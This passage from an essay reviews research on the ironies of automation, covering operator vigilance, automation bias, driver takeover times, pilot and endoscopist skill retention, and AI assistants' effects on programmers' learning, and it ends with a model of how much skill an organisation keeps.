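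New tasks can also cause accidents at sea. Strauch describes a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they raised the limit on how sharply it could steer, partly to silence the alarms. They then handed over to the second mate, who knew nothing about the settings. When the turns grew worse, the second mate switched to manual steering and set off a series of larger and larger swings until the ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Bainbridge had warned that a person who takes over may make a process oscillate and then be unable to tell whether the system or their own corrections are at fault.

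The new tasks also tend to come when people are already busy. When something goes wrong, people have to gather more information, talk to each other more and decide faster. Woods and Sarter point out that this is also when people are most likely to have to reprogram the automation or work out what it is doing. Automation that helps mainly when the work is easy is much less useful than the hours it saves would suggest.

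Automation can create new tasks and still reduce the total work. Airliners used to need a crew of three and now need two, so the new tasks did not cancel the saving. Woods and Sarter report that most misunderstandings between crews and automation had no serious consequences, because skilled pilots worked around them. They take this as a reason to invest in skill, but it is also evidence that the combination of skilled pilots and automation usually works.

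Dekker and Woods want designers to ask how to make people and machines get along, rather than who does what. Lintern (2012), in *Work-focused analysis and design*, grants that such critics raise real problems but thinks their remedy would be counterproductive and could cripple the discipline if widely adopted. De Winter and Dodou report a blunter version of Lintern's reply, that nobody who gives up on function allocation can expect to work with engineers. Lintern is right about this. The engineers of the 777 had to decide whether the pilot or the autothrottle would control speed after a pilot moved the thrust levers, and attention to teamwork would not have spared them that decision. Dekker and Woods add that the decision creates further work, such as knowing which of the two is in control, and that the designer has to assign that work as well.

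### Norman: too little feedback

The cognitive scientist Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, agrees with the critics about what goes wrong, but attributes it to machines that work silently rather than to too much automation.

In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The aircraft would have turned to the right, but the autopilot kept correcting until it could correct no further. The crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered control. On another flight, an autopilot compensated for a fuel leak that was making one wing lighter, without alerting the crew. The second officer noticed an odd fuel reading and mentioned it. The captain looked around the cockpit, saw that the control wheel was turned to the right, and found the problem.

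Norman imagines that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. For the captain, this is also a kind of automation, since someone else is flying. But a first officer who had to push the wheel further and further to the right would probably have said so. Norman concludes that people lose track of a process when nothing keeps them informed, whether a person or a machine is controlling it.

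Norman also cites a small airliner that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 with no automation involved. The captain had become incapacitated during the approach, and may already have been dead. The first officer made the required calls and got no answer, but did not find this strange because the captain, who was also president of the airline, hardly ever answered. The case shows that people can lose track of what is happening without automation. It also weakens the comparison with the talkative first officer, since human colleagues sometimes say as little as an autopilot does. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

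Better feedback is also harder to provide than it sounds. In the fuel leak, the autopilot was turning the control wheel in front of the pilots, so in a sense the information was there. When Norman took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator, the second officer again missed the wheel's position, despite having read the accident report. A device that comments on everything would be no better, because crews would come to treat it as a back-seat driver. Norman wanted something like the ordinary conversation of a good crew, but admitted that nobody knew how to build it. A language model can now describe a fuel imbalance in plain words, but it is still difficult to decide which of the many small changes in a flight deserve a remark.

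Feedback addresses only part of Bainbridge's argument. It would help an operator know what the process is doing, which matters because, as she warned, automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it. But it would not give the operator practice at controlling the process. A pilot who learns at once that an engine is losing power still has to fly the aircraft, perhaps after months of leaving that to the autopilot.

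Norman thought there were solutions other than more feedback. In his view, the automation of 1989 was intelligent enough to take over routine work but not to handle every abnormality or keep people properly informed, so designers should make it either less intelligent or more so. A machine that never failed and could cope with every situation would need no operator, and therefore no feedback. In a later essay on automated cars, he restated the point as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete.

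### Do the gaps last, and must a person fill them?

As Norman's remark about perfect equipment suggests, the whole argument depends on there still being tasks that the machine cannot do and that a person has to do instead. Losing the easy work also may not always make the hard work harder. Bainbridge cites simulator studies with mixed results. In one, pilots using the autopilot reported planning less deeply when the problem was the weather but planning more when the problem was the aircraft, presumably because they no longer had to fly it by hand at the same time.

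Suppose the gaps do close over time. The bank's clerk, again with invented numbers, had 20 hard payments a day and got one in ten wrong, or two mistakes a day. New software correctly handles eight of the 20. The 12 that remain are the most confusing, and the clerk now gets a quarter of them wrong, so the bank has three mistakes a day instead of two. A later version leaves the clerk only one payment a day. Even if the clerk always gets it wrong, the bank has one mistake a day, fewer than before it automated anything.

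The human work became harder at every step, but the results got worse and then better. Bainbridge's conclusion about the difficulty of the work can therefore hold even as a system becomes safer. Norman described the bad period in the middle. Its length depends on how fast the machine improves and how fast the person's performance declines, both of which vary by job.

Strauch, who defends Bainbridge's ironies, reports figures consistent with this. In 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year. When he wrote, the most recent fatal commercial jet accident there was at San Francisco in 2013. Strauch credits more reliable equipment, terrain and weather warnings, better procedures and better training, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. They do rule out the simple reading of Bainbridge that more automation means more accidents.

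Case studies cannot show how common the ironies are. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed cases from three fields that depend on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. They also found a new one in cloud computing, where computing power is so cheap that developers can buy it without following company procedures, and so build less dependable systems. They acknowledge that they relied on published cases and could not say how widespread the problems were. Strauch's accident cases have the same limitation, because investigators write reports when a takeover fails but seldom when the automation works or a pilot quietly corrects it.

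Strauch thinks the ironies will remain because no developer can credibly promise a system free of anomalies, so regulators and the public will insist on having operators. Bainbridge likewise wrote that there would always be substantial human involvement, because some automation is not worth its cost and the public will not accept high-risk systems without people. These reasons depend on cost and trust, which can change, and passengers already ride in driverless taxis.

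The premise that designers automate what they can specify is also weaker now that machines learn from examples. These machines are more likely to fail in situations unlike their examples. Those situations are still the rare and irregular ones, but developers can add them to the examples once they have occurred.

Automating a task that machines previously couldn't do can create new problems, however. Strauch complains that designers keep adding functions, often more than operators can master in the training they get. The mode change that surprised the crew at San Francisco was part of the automation's design. The number of tasks a machine can now do is a poor guide to how many new ways it can surprise people.

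Not every gap needs a person. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and automatic responses to failures too fast for people to handle. The bank's software could hold a doubtful payment until the next morning. A clerk would still have to look at it, but would have time to read the file and ask a colleague, which would avoid much of the difficulty of a sudden takeover. However, customers will not tolerate a bank that holds every tenth payment, and some systems cannot stop at all. An airliner with a failing engine has to stay in the air until it reaches a runway, and the pilots have to get it there if the autopilot cannot.

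## How well can people watch automation and take over when it fails?

Someone who supervises a machine has to notice when it goes wrong, understand the situation and act in time. People can fail at this because their attention fades, they rely on the machine too much, or they no longer know what the process is doing. These failures can look alike from outside, but they need different remedies. A rest break helps a tired operator but does little for an alert one who misunderstands the situation.

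### Fading attention

Vigilance is psychologists' term for the ability to stay attentive over a long watch. The classic experiment on it dates from the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators searching for submarines missed them late in a watch. The psychologist Mackworth had volunteers watch a plain dial whose pointer moved one small step every second. About twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers missed about one jump in six in the first half-hour and about one in four during the rest of the two-hour session.

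The decline was moderate and came mostly early, and people still caught about three-quarters of the jumps at the end. Mackworth's test was harder than most monitoring jobs in one way, because a jump was over in a second and left no trace, whereas a falling pressure usually stays on the display. But it was also much easier, because there was something to find every two or three minutes. Researchers have since observed similar declines in people who watch computer networks for intruders, operate partly automated trains or supervise industrial processes.

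### Complacency and misplaced trust

People can also miss failures when they are busy. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine failed to detect some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to notice themselves. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the undetected malfunctions than those with alternating reliability.

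"Complacency" may be too harsh a word. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected malfunctions very well, however reliable the automation was. They neglected monitoring only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. A busy person who pays less attention to a task that a machine already covers may be making sensible use of limited time, though this is a mistake if the malfunctions matter more than the steering. The experiment also doesn't offer designers an easy remedy, because buyers wouldn't accept an autopilot designed to become less reliable every ten minutes.

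Even experienced professionals can perform worse with imperfect automation than without it. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman gave fully qualified air traffic controllers a decision aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The controllers worked in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots and controllers would share decisions. When the aid was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. A single conflict is weak evidence, but the result matters because controllers are there to catch conflicts.

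Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, when other evidence shows it is wrong. Lee and Seppelt describe a severe case on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship lost its GPS signal, and the navigation system began estimating the position from speed and heading. The electronic chart showed the intended course while the ship drifted many miles off it. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours, disregarding boats in the area, lights on the shore and changes in the colour of the water, and discovered the problem when the ship ran aground. Their trust in the chart contributed to the accident, but the chart also did not show how reliable its position data were.

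Lee and Seppelt call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, but often it doesn't match. Trust changes slowly, so people may still distrust a machine long after it has started working well again. Trust can also depend on the colours and layout of the screen. Telling operators to be more suspicious is therefore a poor general remedy, since some of them will then ignore the machine when it is right.

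### Losing track of the process

The *Royal Majesty*'s crew also lacked situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a process, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied situation awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They gave participants a navigation task and an expert system (a program that makes decisions from stored rules), and varied how much control the participants kept. When the expert system failed, the participants had to decide for themselves. Those with low situation awareness took longer to decide. Awareness suffered less when participants had kept more control.

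Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. This fits an older finding from memory research that people remember things they produced themselves better than things they read. A navigator who has compared three routes and chosen one knows why the other two were worse, while someone who watched a program choose may remember much less of the same map.

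If this is right, a better display will solve only part of the problem. It would also explain why the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have not been controlling a process respond more slowly and less well, can appear within a single laboratory session. Skill loss is a separate process, and one session is too short for it to occur.

### Taking back control of a car

By far the most data on takeovers comes from driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. The average takeover time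 was 2.72 seconds, during which a car travelling at 110 kilometres per hour covers about 83 metres.

Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions. Much of this range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. In one experiment, drivers had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave people little reason to hurry. A slow takeover therefore doesn't always mean that the driver couldn't have acted faster, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers separate ability from motivation.

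Comparisons within the same study are more informative. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29. Closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, and drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner when the warning included a sound or vibration than when it was purely visual. Both of these results come from only a few studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. This is encouraging for training, but it also means experiments with repeated takeovers underestimate how long an unprepared driver needs.

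Average response times are a poor basis for deciding how much warning a car should give. Martens and Zhang (2020) caution in their lecture *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers may take much longer than the average and that collisions happen among the slowest. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found the same pattern of many fairly quick drivers and a long tail of slow ones. In one experiment they cite, older drivers who were reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If those times followed a log-normal distribution, which is common for response times, about one driver in six would have taken more than six seconds. The situation was not urgent, so some of them could probably have responded faster.

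Liang and colleagues propose that cars predict how long the current driver will need to take over and add a margin. Giving everyone a very long warning could lead drivers to mistake an early request for a false alarm. They note that takeovers in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. From 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, they calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds. Ordinary drivers may take longer, since the drivers in these cases were probably testers whose job was to watch the car.

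Faster takeovers are not necessarily safer. Sekadakis and Yannis, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, reviewed 51 studies and found that faster takeovers went with harsher manoeuvres, more variation in lane position and moderately more crashes. Haste may have caused the crashes, or dangerous situations may have caused both the haste and the crashes. They also found shorter takeover times in heavy traffic and longer ones after urgent requests, whereas Zhang and colleagues found roughly the opposite. It would not be safe to design a car around either average takeover time.

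All these warnings depend on the car detecting that the driver must take over. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe a simulator study of silent failures, in which the automation stopped working without a warning. In one drive, participants read signs along the road, which kept their eyes on it. In the other, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear shift. With the extra task, they took longer to regain control and strayed out of their lane more often. Their eyes also moved more erratically after the failure, presumably because they were searching both the road and the dashboard for an explanation.

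Level 2 cars rely on drivers to catch such failures, but researchers have not settled how much attention drivers give this task. Vasta and Biondi (2025) did a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, because earlier studies had conflicting results. Some found that partial automation left drivers with a poor level of mental workload, while others found a workload similar to that of manual driving.

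### More automation, worse failures?

These studies mostly compare people who have automation with people who don't, or distracted people with undistracted ones, but a designer usually has to decide how much to automate. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the conventional view that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance after a failure, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. For example, a surgeon with a highly automated navigation aid should work faster and more accurately than one with a simpler aid, but do worse if the aid fails.

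Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result. They calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if the result always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

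| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The drop was sharpest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This fits the idea that people stay informed by making decisions. However, only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a complete breakdown, so the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks.

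The meta-analysis also gave little support to the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best. Each increase in automation seemed to do some harm when the automation failed. The researchers recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where manual takeover is a serious concern.

Results varied considerably between experiments. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. In the meta-analysis, this experiment scored positively for both awareness and workload, so operators with more automation knew more about the situation and also felt busier. Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment scored zero on every measure, even though the aid had helped controllers when it worked and one conflict had been harder to detect when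 it failed. The ranking method was too coarse to capture results like these.

Tau also measures how consistent an effect is, not how large. An aid that always saves a minute and one that always saves a second would both score +1. A designer can't use these figures to work out whether the routine benefit outweighs the harm from a bad takeover.

### The dispute over professional operators

The engineers Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning set out their objections to the trade-off in 2018, in an exchange with David Kaber, who had worked on several of the experiments in the meta-analysis. Kaber accepted that the experiments gave inconsistent results and that models based on levels of automation were imprecise. But he considered the models useful, wanted researchers to refine them, and was reluctant to discard them without a replacement.

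In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the idea had been in its infancy for 65 years. They suspected that the concepts themselves were faulty, in which case finer divisions would not help. At a workshop on automated oil drilling that Jamieson attended, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. They are right that having no replacement is a weak reason to keep a model that predicts badly, because a misleading rule can leave a designer worse off than no rule.

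Their main complaint about the evidence was that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no consistent difference in the remaining two. This is a good reason not to apply the meta-analysis directly to a power station, but it is not much evidence against the trade-off, because only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown.

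Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system manually and with help from a computer system at three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although it had been predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

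Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment did not test what happens when a computer aid breaks down or recommends a wrong step. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer system that guided the crews kept working, and a working aid might well help people deal with a stuck valve. They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it left half of the trade-off untested.

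Their objection to the measure of awareness is also reasonable. The measure was based on operators' judgments of how important various plant readings were in a given situation, but someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues would have preferred questions about current values. They also thought that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference in failure performance, and they noted that the operators' own ratings of being out of the loop followed the predicted pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning had given those ratings little weight because the performance measures did not show that pattern.

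The objection about the valve is the most important, but the experiment is still relevant. Bainbridge and other critics worried about operators dealing with faults in the plant as well as in their software. Jamieson and Skraaning found no sign that more automated procedures made trained crews worse at handling plant faults. This is evidence against the broad claim that more automation always leaves people less able to cope, though the narrower claim about a broken aid may still be true.

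Several differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results. Licensed operators understand the plant well enough to recover from a poor start, while students with a few hours' training may know only the task on the screen. Control-room crews can also check each other's work, which most laboratory participants can't do because they work alone. The studies also involved different kinds of failure. It would take an experiment to tell how much each difference matters, with professional crews using the same aid at several degrees of automation, both when it works and when it gives wrong instructions.

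### How often a person sees a failure

Even a realistic simulator has far more failures per hour than most real jobs. Suppose an automatic system fails once in 10,000 hours, and an operator supervises it for 2,000 hours a year. The operator will see one failure every five years on average. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, the operator will see one every fifty years. Assuming failures occur at random, an operator with a 40-year career would then have about a 45 per cent chance of never seeing one.

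An operator whose system has run well for decades has reason to expect that the next hour will be uneventful too. Mackworth's volunteers, by contrast, had 24 jumps of a clock hand an hour to keep them alert. Real operators don't necessarily perform worse, because they have alarms, colleagues and training that most laboratory participants lack. But their performance is hard to measure, because unexpected failures may be fifty years apart, which is too long for an experiment.

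As with the bank's fraud checks, worse human performance need not mean worse results for the whole organisation. A company with 1,000 such operators, each supervising one system, would have 200 failures a year at the original reliability. If operators mishandled one in ten, 20 would go badly. With more reliable systems, there would be only 20 failures a year, so even if operators mishandled half of them, only ten would go badly. The improvement in reliability would be cancelled out only if operators mishandled every failure, ten times the original rate.

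This calculation assumes that failures are equally serious before and after the improvement. If engineers have removed the simple faults and left the dangerous ones, the company may gain less. The company may also use the better reliability to save on staff, for instance by having each operator watch ten systems. Each operator would then see a failure every five years again, but would have ten processes to keep track of when it happened.

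## Do people lose their skills when machines do the routine work?

An operator who sees a failure once in fifty years gets almost no practice at handling one. Operators' ability to do the job may fade over months and years, but takeover experiments mostly test people who can still do it.

People who lose a skill through disuse can usually recover it with some practice, but people who never learned it have to be taught from scratch. That takes as long as it ever did, and eventually there may be nobody left to teach them. Bainbridge reported this worry in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring automated plants. The plants relied on skills that the next generation would not have, and a company in that position might notice nothing wrong for twenty years.

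Hand skills and thinking skills may also fade at different rates. Bainbridge expected both to decline. Operators would time and size their control movements less precisely, and would be slow to recall knowledge they seldom used.

### Airline pilots

Researchers had tested part of this in 1971, as Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) recount in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations. US rules still reflect this difference. Pilots who haven't flown for almost two years may still fly in good visibility without passengers, but after six months without flying they may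 no longer fly on instruments.

Airline pilots have a different problem, since they fly all the time but with automation. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator. The pilots flew on autopilot, then by hand with the flight director's guidance, then by hand without it. All had once trained thoroughly in flying without either aid, but only two said they still practised it even sometimes.

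Their manual flying skills were mostly fine. On the arrival, they missed 15 per cent of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots when flying without either aid, compared with 8 per cent on autopilot, but that difference could be due to chance. They did worst when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. Flying by hand, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director but only 2 without it, so flying with some automation can evidently be harder than flying with less.

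Navigation went much worse. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which follows the route and shows it on a map, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 reached it. But only one completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Four read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then didn't descend to it. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach.

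The researchers also disabled the system that alerts pilots to instrument failures, then made some instruments fail. Nearly all the pilots remarked that something was wrong, but when an altimeter lagged, 12 of them followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were working. When every airspeed reading was false, the kind of fault that preceded the loss of Air France 447, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times.

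Casner and colleagues think hand skills lasted because the pilots had once practised them until they needed no thought. Navigation, however, requires continual thought about where the aircraft is and what comes next. The pilots still knew how to work the radio, but they failed to look at the chart and keep track of these things. The flight management computer tracks them automatically, so a pilot who uses it can get out of the habit.

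Pilots who supervise the computer closely should be able to keep the habit, for instance by checking each new course against the chart. The experimenters tested whether pilots were paying this much attention by asking them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the computer and 5 per cent without it. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56).

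With 16 pilots, that correlation is weak evidence about causes. Inattentive pilots may navigate worse whatever equipment they usually fly with. The experiment also had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that still navigated by beacon, so some of the gap between hand and thinking skills may arise because navigating is harder than holding a speed. A real copilot would also point out mistakes, but the copilot in the experiment had orders not to.

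Two other studies, both described in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), suggest that manual skills fade as well. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) measured how airline pilots in a simulator moved the controls and how closely they held the flight path, and found a link between manual handling and recent flying experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school did.

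This conflicts with Casner and colleagues less than it seems. They counted an error only when a pilot strayed by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or went off the scale of the course indicator. A pilot can fly noticeably less smoothly than before and still stay well within those limits. They also described the pilots' hand flying as somewhat rusty.

Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots at one time, which cannot establish that automation "erodes" flying skills, as their subtitle claims. Pilots who often fly by hand may do so because they are good at it. Still, if skills never faded, total experience should predict performance at least as well as recent practice does.

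### Doctors looking for polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes them. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Doctors then worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before the introduction and 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the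 drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

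The increased workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this increase might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Doctors who hurry see less, but Budzyń and colleagues could not check whether this had happened because they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

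Detection was also low on the days with AI, at 25.3 per cent. In trials, AI usually raises detection by about 8 points, but here detection with AI was no better than the doctors had managed alone a few months earlier. Haste or a change in patients would explain low detection on both kinds of day. Deskilling could also explain it, if the AI made up for only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that some trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it.

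Even if AI caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, not many fewer than before, so they can hardly have been short of practice. To rule out ordinary changes in skill over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. That is reasonable, but it also makes a loss of skill less likely. Reduced effort is more plausible, and it would need a different remedy. Doctors who get used to a machine pointing out polyps may look less carefully when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, citing an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI.

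Later studies have not found the same drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas. Experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was about the same as their starting rate. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after AI use had ended, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both results could be right if the drop is temporary.

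A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in this respect. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so doctors alternated between working with and without it for three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at it became better. But three years of experience could have improved the doctors enough to hide some harm caused by the AI. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers said that studies of deskilling differed too much for definite conclusions. Budzyń and two colleagues, answering letters about their own study, fairly described it as hypothesis-generating. So far there is one worrying result about how doctors perform on days without AI, and no good evidence that they permanently lose the skill.

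### Learning with a machine's help

Experienced doctors and pilots learned their skills before the automation arrived. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were still learning. They asked 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it, and the AI group scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer would most need to check an AI's code. People who write code by hand get practice at debugging because they have to find their own mistakes.

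Shen and Tamkin also watched how people used the assistant, and sorted them into six patterns. Programmers learned little if they had the AI write the code, gradually handed more of the work to it, or kept asking it to fix their errors. Three other patterns preserved learning:

- Some asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves.
- Some asked for explanations along with the code.
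- Some had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood what it had written.

The comparison between the two groups is strong because access to the AI was randomly assigned. The comparison between patterns is weaker because each pattern described only a handful of people, who had chosen their own way of working. Programmers who ask conceptual questions might have learned the library anyway. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people learned in one session. As Gan and Gan note, this is evidence about how skills form, not how they decay over years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, raise the same concern about people who may never develop the skills to oversee AI agents.

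Training with machine help can also be associated with better learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors who had recently finished training in colonoscopy, three with AI and three without. In each doctor's first 1,000 independent examinations, all without AI, those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients and the others in 30.3 per cent. The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to the groups, so one or two talented doctors may account for the difference.

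If the result is real, one plausible reason is that the doctors still had to make decisions. The colonoscopy system puts a box around a suspected polyp, much as a teacher might point to it, and the doctor then looks and decides, hundreds of times. When an assistant writes the whole program, the learner has nothing to decide. The doctors also had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, whereas the programmers could finish their task without understanding it.

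### Why a sensible organisation might let skills go

An organisation could pay to keep its people in practice. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model to work out how much skill it would choose to keep. Their imaginary organisation looks for one known kind of error, such as a particular fault in software, using trained people and an automatic checker that is sometimes unavailable. The model works as follows:

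1. The evidence adds up. It comes from three sources: what anyone could see without special training, what trained people can see, and what the checker finds. With more evidence in total, the organisation catches more errors for the same number of false alarms.
2. Extra evidence is worth less when there is already plenty. A better checker therefore reduces the value of human skill while it is working.
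3. Skill decays without practice or training, and both cost money. The organisation weighs that cost against the harm from missed errors, so with a better checker it pays for less skill.
4. When the checker fails, the organisation has only the skill it kept. It starts retraining immediately, but the benefit comes later.

In the illustration, Gan and Gan fix false alarms at 5 per cent, which makes the probability of catching an error Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645). Here K is human skill, 0.25 is what untrained people contribute, and G is what the checker contributes, which falls to zero when the checker fails. Φ(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x.

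Suppose K is 0.48. With a weak checker (G = 2.25), one more unit of skill raises detection from about 53 to 64 per cent. With a strong checker (G = 16), the same unit raises it only from 99.3 to 99.5 per cent, which hardly justifies paying for it. During an outage it would raise detection from about 21 to 37 per cent, but the organisation has to pay for the skill even when it doesn't badly need it.

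Gan and Gan calculated what three organisations would do after the checker had worked without interruption for a long time:

| Checker | Skill kept (K) | Errors caught while it works | At the start of an outage | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (G = 2.25) | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium (G = 6.25) | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong (G = 16) | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

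These illustrative figures come from a simulation whose parameters Gan and Gan chose, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

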